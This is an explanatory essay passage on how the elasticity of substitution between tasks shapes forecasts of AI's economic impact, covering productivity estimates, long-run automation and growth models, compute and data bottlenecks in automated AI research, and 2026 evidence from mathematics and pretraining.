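Most other projections, like Jones and Tonetti's forecast, depend on both σ and the pace of automation. Over the next decade, σ affects how much output rises when AI speeds up some tasks but not others. In models that continue until machines can do everything, σ affects the path to that point but not what happens afterwards.

### A ten-year estimate from chatbot use

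Anthropic has published the same projection for several values of σ. The projection starts from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which used about 100,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the work would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. The median estimated time saving was 84%. Randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, ranging from 56% to below zero.

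Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time, such as programmers spending 23% of it writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. Anthropic took the logarithm of each task's speedup and weighted it by the task's share of working time and the occupation's share of US wages. It assumed no speedup for tasks that did not appear in the data. If the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year, to nearly double its usual rate.

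This method relies on Hulten's theorem, which leaves out σ. For large speedups, that amounts to assuming σ = 1. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a CES formula for the tasks within each occupation:

S = [f_1 s_1^((σ−1)/σ) + f_2 s_2^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here S is the occupation's overall speedup, f is a task's share of working time and s is that task's speedup. Suppose AI makes the two programming tasks above, which take up 38% of working time, five times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Output per programmer rises by 44% at σ = 0.5, by 84% at σ = 1 and by 105% at σ = 1.5.

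For the whole economy, the extra growth falls from 1.8 percentage points a year to 0.7–0.9 at σ = 0.5, and rises to 2.2–2.6 at σ = 1.5. The ranges cover both chatbot conversations and requests from software that companies connect to Claude. Software requests are concentrated in fewer tasks, so σ has a larger effect on the estimate for them.

The formula holds the hours spent on each task fixed. If programmers can shift time to the slower tasks, σ = 0.5 implies a gain of 60%, not 44%. With that freedom, they would gain 44% if tasks could not replace each other at all (σ = 0), because the old day's work would take 0.38/5 + 0.62, or 70%, of a day. This equivalence holds in every occupation, so the estimate of 0.7–0.9 points is a lower bound for complementary tasks within jobs, given these speedups. It is not a lower bound for the economy, because Anthropic still used Hulten's theorem to combine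 occupations, so in its estimate slow progress in nursing does not hold back the gains from faster programming.

AI also fails at some tasks. When Anthropic multiplied the time savings by Claude's success rates, the estimate at σ = 1 fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations and 1.0 for software requests. At σ = 0.5, the adjustment lowered the estimates by about 0.1 points, to 0.8 and 0.6. When tasks are complements, the tasks that AI does not speed up already limit output, so a smaller speedup on the other tasks lowers the estimate less.

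The choice of tasks matters more than either adjustment. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a sample of a million conversations, and chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Lowering the threshold to 15 would raise the estimate to about 5 points a year.

### Small gains on many tasks, or large gains on a few

σ has much less effect in another 2026 projection. In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) modelled the long-run effects of generative AI on Australia across 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, firms choose the cheapest of three methods: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment with AI. The total number of workers is fixed, but they can change occupations, and firms add capital until its return is back to normal.

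With an elasticity between tasks of 0.5, GDP rises by 29.8% over roughly two decades, or about 1.3% a year. Extra capital accounts for about two thirds of the increase. Because more output has to go into investment, consumption rises by only 16.2%. Workers use AI for 47% of the tasks they did before, and machines take over another 9%.

Lennox and Dixon varied the elasticity between tasks from 0.25 to 0.75, and also varied the elasticity between tasks and other capital. They report that these conventional elasticities had modest effects, while changing how AI's productivity gains differ between tasks had a much larger effect. They draw these gains from a Fréchet distribution, whose shape parameter, α, determines how rare very large gains are. Among very large gains, a gain twice as large is about 128 times rarer at α = 7 and about 8 times rarer at α = 3.

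Moving from α = 7 to α = 3 roughly doubles the GDP gain. The share of tasks that use AI rises by much less, from 49% to 60%, so most of the difference must come from larger gains on individual tasks. There is little evidence on the right value of α, so the 29.8% figure is very uncertain even if σ is exactly 0.5.

A simpler economy helps explain why σ matters so much more in Anthropic's exercise. Suppose AI improves half of all tasks, and workers can move freely between tasks:

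| The improved half becomes | Output at σ = 0 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% more productive | +11.1% | +11.5% | +11.8% |
| 5 times as productive | +67% | +91% | +124% |
| infinitely productive | +100% | +300% | no limit |

For a gain of 25%, σ hardly matters. For a fivefold gain, it almost doubles the effect. As an approximation, in logarithms,

output gain ≈ average gain − (1−σ)/2 × variance of gains across tasks

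The correction depends on the variance, so it grows with the square of the differences between tasks. Anthropic's data include very large speedups on some tasks and none on others. In the Australian model, gains are more moderate and AI affects most occupations. Lennox and Dixon also find that spending shifts only modestly towards slowly improving industries, which they attribute to how evenly AI affects industries.

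*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, all with σ = 0.5. By then, AI performs 4%, 12% or 30% of the economy's work and makes that work 35%, 57% or 123% more productive. GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. The largest GDP gain is about 20 times the smallest, and none of that difference comes from σ.

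Korinek and colleagues do not report results for other values of σ, but these can be calculated from their equations. In the most extreme scenario, the GDP gain with full employment is about 41% at σ = 0.2, 43% at σ = 0.5 and 47% at σ = 0.8. The published figure is lower, at 32%, because it includes unemployment among displaced office workers. The gain depends more on how easily the economy can add capital. In the same scenario with unemployment, it ranges from 21% when capital is hard to expand to 43% when any amount is available at the usual return.

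These effects of σ are small because people still do 70% of the work in 2030 and AI's advantage over them is only about twofold. σ could still have a large effect if cognitive work became almost free.

### When machines take over the remaining tasks

Economists' models of the longer run mostly build on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They applied the idea behind Baumol's cost disease to AI. Capital does a share β of the tasks and people do the rest, so output is

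Y = [β (K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β) (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is capital and L is labour, each measured by how much work it can do. If σ is below one and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth and capital's share of income can both stay steady, even though automation never stops. The ceiling on output then rises at a constant rate, as in Jones and Tonetti's intermediate case.

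At full automation (β = 1), labour disappears from the formula and output equals K for every value of σ. Growth then depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Trammell and Korinek write output in this case as AK, where A is output per unit of capital. If people save a share s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the growth rate is sA − δ.

For example, suppose a unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year, a quarter of output goes into new capital, and 5% of capital wears out annually. Output then grows by 2.5% a year, not much faster than US growth today. If better technology doubles A, the output per unit of capital, growth rises to 10% a year, and continued improvement raises it further. Full automation therefore removes the limit set by human labour but does not by itself produce explosive growth. Automating research as well makes A rise faster,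 and in some versions of the model output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Whether full automation ever happens is a separate question, which Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh address in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If it has no limit, people may always have work that machines cannot do, and wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

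Suppose machines can handle tasks 10% more complex each year. If the hardest human task is ten times as complex as anything machines can do now, full automation takes 24 years, whatever σ is. Now suppose there is no hardest task, and tasks twice as complex are half as common. The human share of tasks then falls by about 9% a year but never reaches zero. If workers move to the remaining tasks, σ affects growth permanently, with the ceiling on output rising by 10% a year at σ = 0, 15% at σ = 0.3 and 21% at σ = 0.5.

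*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case for much faster growth and argues, among other things, that quickly automating a large share of tasks would raise output enormously even if some bottlenecks remained. The ceilings calculated earlier support this. If the automated share rose from today's 81% to 99% and displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, the ceiling would rise 19-fold at σ = 0 and 67-fold at σ = 0.3.

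| Time to go from 81% to 99% | Annual rise in the ceiling, σ = 0 | Annual rise in the ceiling, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 52% |
| 20 years | 16% | 23% |
| 40 years | 8% | 11% |

The ceiling could therefore rise by more than 30% a year for a decade even if tasks could not replace each other at all. Actual growth would probably be slower, since building the machines and moving workers into new jobs would take time. Growth would slow again if automation stopped at 99%. Still, complementarity alone does not rule out explosive growth, and the speed of automation matters at least as much as σ.

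Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. According to Trammell and Korinek, they gave about a 50% chance of explosive growth, at least ten times as fast as before, if AI that can do all cognitive tasks arrives this century. The main open questions in their review are regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

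### Computing power and data as limits

In the long-run models above, the pace of automation is mostly an assumption. In Epoch AI's GATE model, it depends on investment in chips, data centres and research. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and run more copies of itself on each. The extra output pays for more investment, so a low σ slows automation by reducing that output. Users set σ and the amount of computing power that full automation requires.

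Whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force can matter as much as σ. At σ = 0.3, letting them move has the same effect on the ceiling as raising σ to 0.59 while they stay out of work. Two forecasters could agree on σ and still predict very different output. After full automation, whether workers move no longer affects output. A shortage of land or natural resources can still limit growth, and the model also includes costs of expanding capital quickly.

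In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve with data from past production, and a low σ makes full automation more likely. Suppose 1% more data about a task makes machines η% more productive at it. If machines have twice as much data about one automated task as about another, they are 2^η times as productive at the first task, and the economy produces 2^(ησ) times as much of it. Production generates new data about the two tasks in the same proportion.

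If ησ is below one, the task with twice the data gains less than twice as much new data as the other task, so the other task catches up and machines eventually take over every task. With η = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, for example, the data-rich task gains only 1.2 times as much. If ησ is above one, the data-rich task pulls further ahead, because buyers keep switching to what machines already do well and the other task generates little new data. Automation may then remain partial. With η = 0.5 and σ = 3, the data-rich task gains 2.8 times as much new data as the other.

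In this model, complementary tasks therefore always lead to full automation when extra data have diminishing returns (η below one). If data from each task also help with other tasks, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows at any σ.

Automation still slows down over time if the capital stock is fixed, but once capital can accumulate, growth becomes explosive even when tasks are strong complements.

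At a given level of automation, a lower σ makes human work scarcer and raises wages. But it also directs production, and therefore data, towards the tasks machines cannot yet do well. Machines then take over those tasks too, and wages stagnate in the long run. When σ is high enough for automation to remain partial, wages grow without limit.

### How much of the disagreement comes from σ

The table compares what the projections assume and how their results change.

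| Projection | σ between tasks | Displaced workers | Full automation | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, with 0.5 and 1.5 as alternatives | Hours on each task stay fixed | No | Extra growth of 1.8 points a year at σ = 1, 0.7–0.9 at 0.5 and 2.2–2.6 at 1.5 |
| Lennox and Dixon | 0.5, with 0.25 and 0.75 as alternatives | Move between tasks and occupations | No | σ has a modest effect, but more very large task-level gains double the GDP effect |
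| Korinek and colleagues | 0.5 | Move, but may be unemployed first | No | AI's reach and power change the 2030 GDP gain from 1.6% to 32% |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Below 1 | Move | Both cases | Growth can be steady under partial automation and accelerate under full automation |
| Korinek and Suh | Constant | Move | Only if task complexity has a limit | The limit on complexity determines whether wages collapse |
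| Epoch AI | Set by the user | Move, or leave the labour force | With enough computing power | Letting workers move is like raising σ from 0.3 to 0.59 |
| *Data-Driven Automation* | Any value | Move | Always if σ is at most 1/η | Data that help with other tasks can bring full automation at any σ |

The assumed σ accounts for only a small part of the disagreement among growth forecasts for the next decade. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, a 300-fold difference. In Anthropic's exercise, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the estimate by a factor of 2 to 2.6.

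Some forecasts differ widely even though σ plays no role in them. Lennox and Dixon cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate, based on Hulten's theorem, that AI will raise productivity by a total of 0.66% over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same theorem but got a result ten times as large because they read the evidence on AI's effects more optimistically.

AI Frontiers attributes the disagreement to which tasks AI can do, how fast institutions let firms adopt it, and whether it can automate innovation. It compares a 0.71% productivity gain over ten years, from another version of Acemoglu's estimate, with a scenario by Korinek in which GDP grows by 18% a year. It calls the difference 25-fold, but that figure divides an annual rate by a ten-year total. The annual rates differ by a factor of more than 200. No plausible change in σ could produce such a gap while AI does only a small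 share of tasks.

σ matters more for forecasts in which machines do most tasks extremely cheaply but people still do the rest. When 90% of tasks are automated and workers move to the others, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling from 27 to 100 times the original output. Barnett's estimates for remote work vary even more, from 1.5-fold to 300-fold, because they also include a σ far above one.

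Forecasters who expect every task to be automated eventually can disagree about σ and still agree about growth after full automation. They would disagree about when full automation arrives, because σ affects how much the economy can invest before then. If some essential tasks always need people, however, σ continues to matter for growth.

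## Complementary tasks in research

In the long-run models above, growth keeps accelerating only if machines keep improving, and that takes research. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it unless production were also automated. Research on AI itself has an especially short feedback loop. In the simplest version, which Epoch AI describes, AI takes over all AI research. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

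In Jones and Tonetti's model, research spending produces ideas directly, but research also consists of tasks, and some of them may be weak links. To develop a drug, people have to choose a target, find a molecule, test it on cells, animals and patients, and decide whether the results justify continuing. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing drugs and chips requires physical processes, whereas AI can write and test software thousands of times on a computer. Oettl expects judgement to remain a human task. AI research doesn't require physical laboratory tests, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other inputs that could run short: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers.

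### How much AI could speed up a field

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that divides a fixed budget among tasks and uses a machine wherever it achieves more per dollar than a person. Progress depends on the share of tasks machines can do (β), how productive they are, and σ between research tasks. (The paper writes σ as θ = (σ−1)/σ.) Suppose machines receive a share s of the budget. They become m times as productive, and people keep a fraction h of the tasks they do now. Research then speeds up by a factor of

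[s × (1 − h(1−β))/β × m^(−(1−σ)) + h(1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The first term covers the machines' tasks and shrinks as machines improve. The second covers the tasks that people keep.

In the paper's main example, σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and they receive a third of the budget. If machines take on half of the human tasks and become ten times as productive, the sum in brackets is 0.158 + 0.333 = 0.491. The exponent is −2, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/0.491², or 4.1. The table gives the speed-up for other cases.

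| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

If machines take over no new tasks, even making them infinitely productive only slightly more than doubles the pace of progress. Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did for growth. A tenfold speedup is impossible here until machines take over about half of the human tasks. If they took over 60%, they would have to become about 100 times as productive, and if they took over 80%, about ten times.

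Even the 2.25 figure may be too high, because research machines include microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings that smarter software does not replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, making it infinitely productive speeds up research by 44%. All these figures describe the initial effect at a given budget. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, the effect on the field's growth rate fades.

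The value of 0.5 for σ is the median from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study compared research with different people, not different machines, so it is indirect evidence about how slow experiments limit fast analysis. Jones also cites Amdahl's law in support, but the law corresponds to σ = 0 in this model, because it already accounts for a processor moving its time to the slow tasks, as the research team moves its budget. With σ = 0, infinite productivity at the machines' current tasks would speed up research by 50% instead of 125%.

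A tenfold speed-up in one field would not raise economic growth tenfold, because slow sectors hold back the rest of the economy too. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. Smaller accelerations would still matter a great deal. Over 150 years, productivity growth of 1.8% a year would multiply living standards about 15-fold, while growth of 2.6% would multiply them almost 50-fold.

### Whether computing power limits AI research

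In AI research, the main dispute is over how far extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. If they can, AI might improve its own algorithms faster and faster without any new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the improvement in algorithm quality, A, as

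improvement in A per year = constant × A^φ × F^λ

F is a CES function of research compute and labour. A higher φ makes ideas easier to find as algorithms improve, and λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, labour grows with A.

When σ between compute and labour is above one, F can grow without limit, and progress explodes if φ + λ exceeds one. When σ is below one, the fixed compute caps F, so an explosion requires φ itself to exceed one. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

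One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, using 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. One version of the model implied that compute and labor are substitutes, and the other implied that they are complements.

| What labour combines with | σ | Standard error | Range in other checks |
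|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.89 to 2.77 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | −0.77 to 0.13 |

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per employee, which makes the two look like substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near their size became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. If progress depends on such experiments, the same purchasing data make compute and researchers look like strong complements.

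The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so a close fit is almost guaranteed, and the estimate of σ depends mostly on how headcount changed. The first version is sensitive to how compute prices are measured. With a different measure, σ falls from above one to 0.89. At that value, there is a limit to how much labour alone can speed up research, but the limit is very high, roughly 300-fold if labour and compute have equal weights.

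Other economists have borrowed elasticities from the wider economy. Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 0.7 for capital and labour in manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would soon run out of compute. With equal weights, unlimited labour would then speed up progress only about sixfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such estimates do not carry over to AI research, for several reasons:

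- They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.
- Factories take years to reorganise around plentiful labour, but fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

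One objection to the third point is that only experiments near the frontier matter, and these take no less compute as the largest models grow. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against the strictest form of complementarity, although more and better researchers may have compensated for the drop in experiments.

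Davidson's preferred range for σ, about 0.83 to 1, rests on a weaker argument. Davidson judges that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, and then picks elasticities that allow it. But that judgement is the point in dispute. The calculation also gives labour and compute equal weights, which puts the ceiling at a 32-fold speed-up when σ = 0.83. If compute has a weight of three quarters, the ceiling is only about fourfold. Davidson put the chance of a software explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%.

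More recently, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a compute limit. That would rule out a σ of 0.5 with equal weights, at which even infinite labour only doubles the pace. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

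However, Anthropic's research compute was growing too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This also weakens Davidson's inference about σ. If labour and compute both double, research effort doubles at every value of σ, so we can learn how well one substitutes for the other only from a period in which one grew much faster.

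Tadepalli uses a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%. Whether an explosion is possible at σ = 1 depends partly on this exponent. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to AI research at 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields. A return above one is enough for an explosion if labour is the only input that matters. If their figures describe labour and compute together, the return to labour alone is 0.55 times as large, or 0.7 to 1.0, and an explosion would then be possible only at the very top of the range.

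Data could be another weak link. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If improving data requires new material from the outside world, AI researchers in a data centre may not keep up that pace. Forethought replies that software progress includes learning to get the same capabilities from less data. Improving data also involves filtering and selection, which AI can do itself.

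Some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs, so progress could slow if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, before the scale of training changes much. Davidson is guessing about how companies work, however, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

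### Whether automated AI research is enough

Faster progress in AI software does not necessarily make the whole economy grow faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help each other. For instance, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips might speed up software research. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, higher output also funds more research. In the model, growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

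In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The 5% is enough because progress in each sector speeds up the others. But software research has no human weak links in this simulation, because it is fully automated by assumption, and the six years start only after that automation is complete.

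Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain this condition with a related model. In it, each 1% improvement in AI technology raises the research that AI can do per unit of compute by η% and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. When AI labour is abundant, η hardly matters because the human tasks limit progress. If researchers move to the remaining human tasks, this limit rises by μ/(1−σ)%, as in the economy-wide calculation. With μ at 0.5, the rise is 1% at σ = 0.5 and about 0.7% at σ = 0.3. A low σ therefore slows the loop, but faster automation can make up for it. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute over computing power.

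### Mathematics and pretraining in 2026

Jones expected AI to have the largest effect in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

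Checking was therefore not a bottleneck, although no person could have read so long a proof in a day. The result shows that AI can do much of the thinking on a problem open since 1859. But when machines do almost every task, research speeds up at any σ, so the result does not show that σ between research tasks is high.

Some human tasks remained even here. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Nobody had to judge whether the question was worth asking, because mathematicians had agreed for over a century that it was. A Lean check can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't establish that a new conjecture is interesting. In drug development, AI may propose better molecules, but researchers still have to wait to see how patients respond.

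The other evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text. OpenAI published 13 models' pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

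This is evidence against the view that AI research had already reached a hard limit. It is weaker evidence on whether AI labour caused the acceleration. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, which fits this timing. If that explanation is right, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a feedback loop from AI research should sustain it.

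Loss also captures only part of what a model can do. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026): OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the trend in OpenAI's loss has a break that does not appear in two such indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

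Even if AI caused the faster decline, pretraining is relatively easy for AI to speed up. A company can measure the loss automatically, run the experiments on its own chips and buy more chips when they run short. Research that depends on clinical trials, telescopes or field surveys has none of these advantages, so the OpenAI data are weak evidence of how much AI will speed it up.
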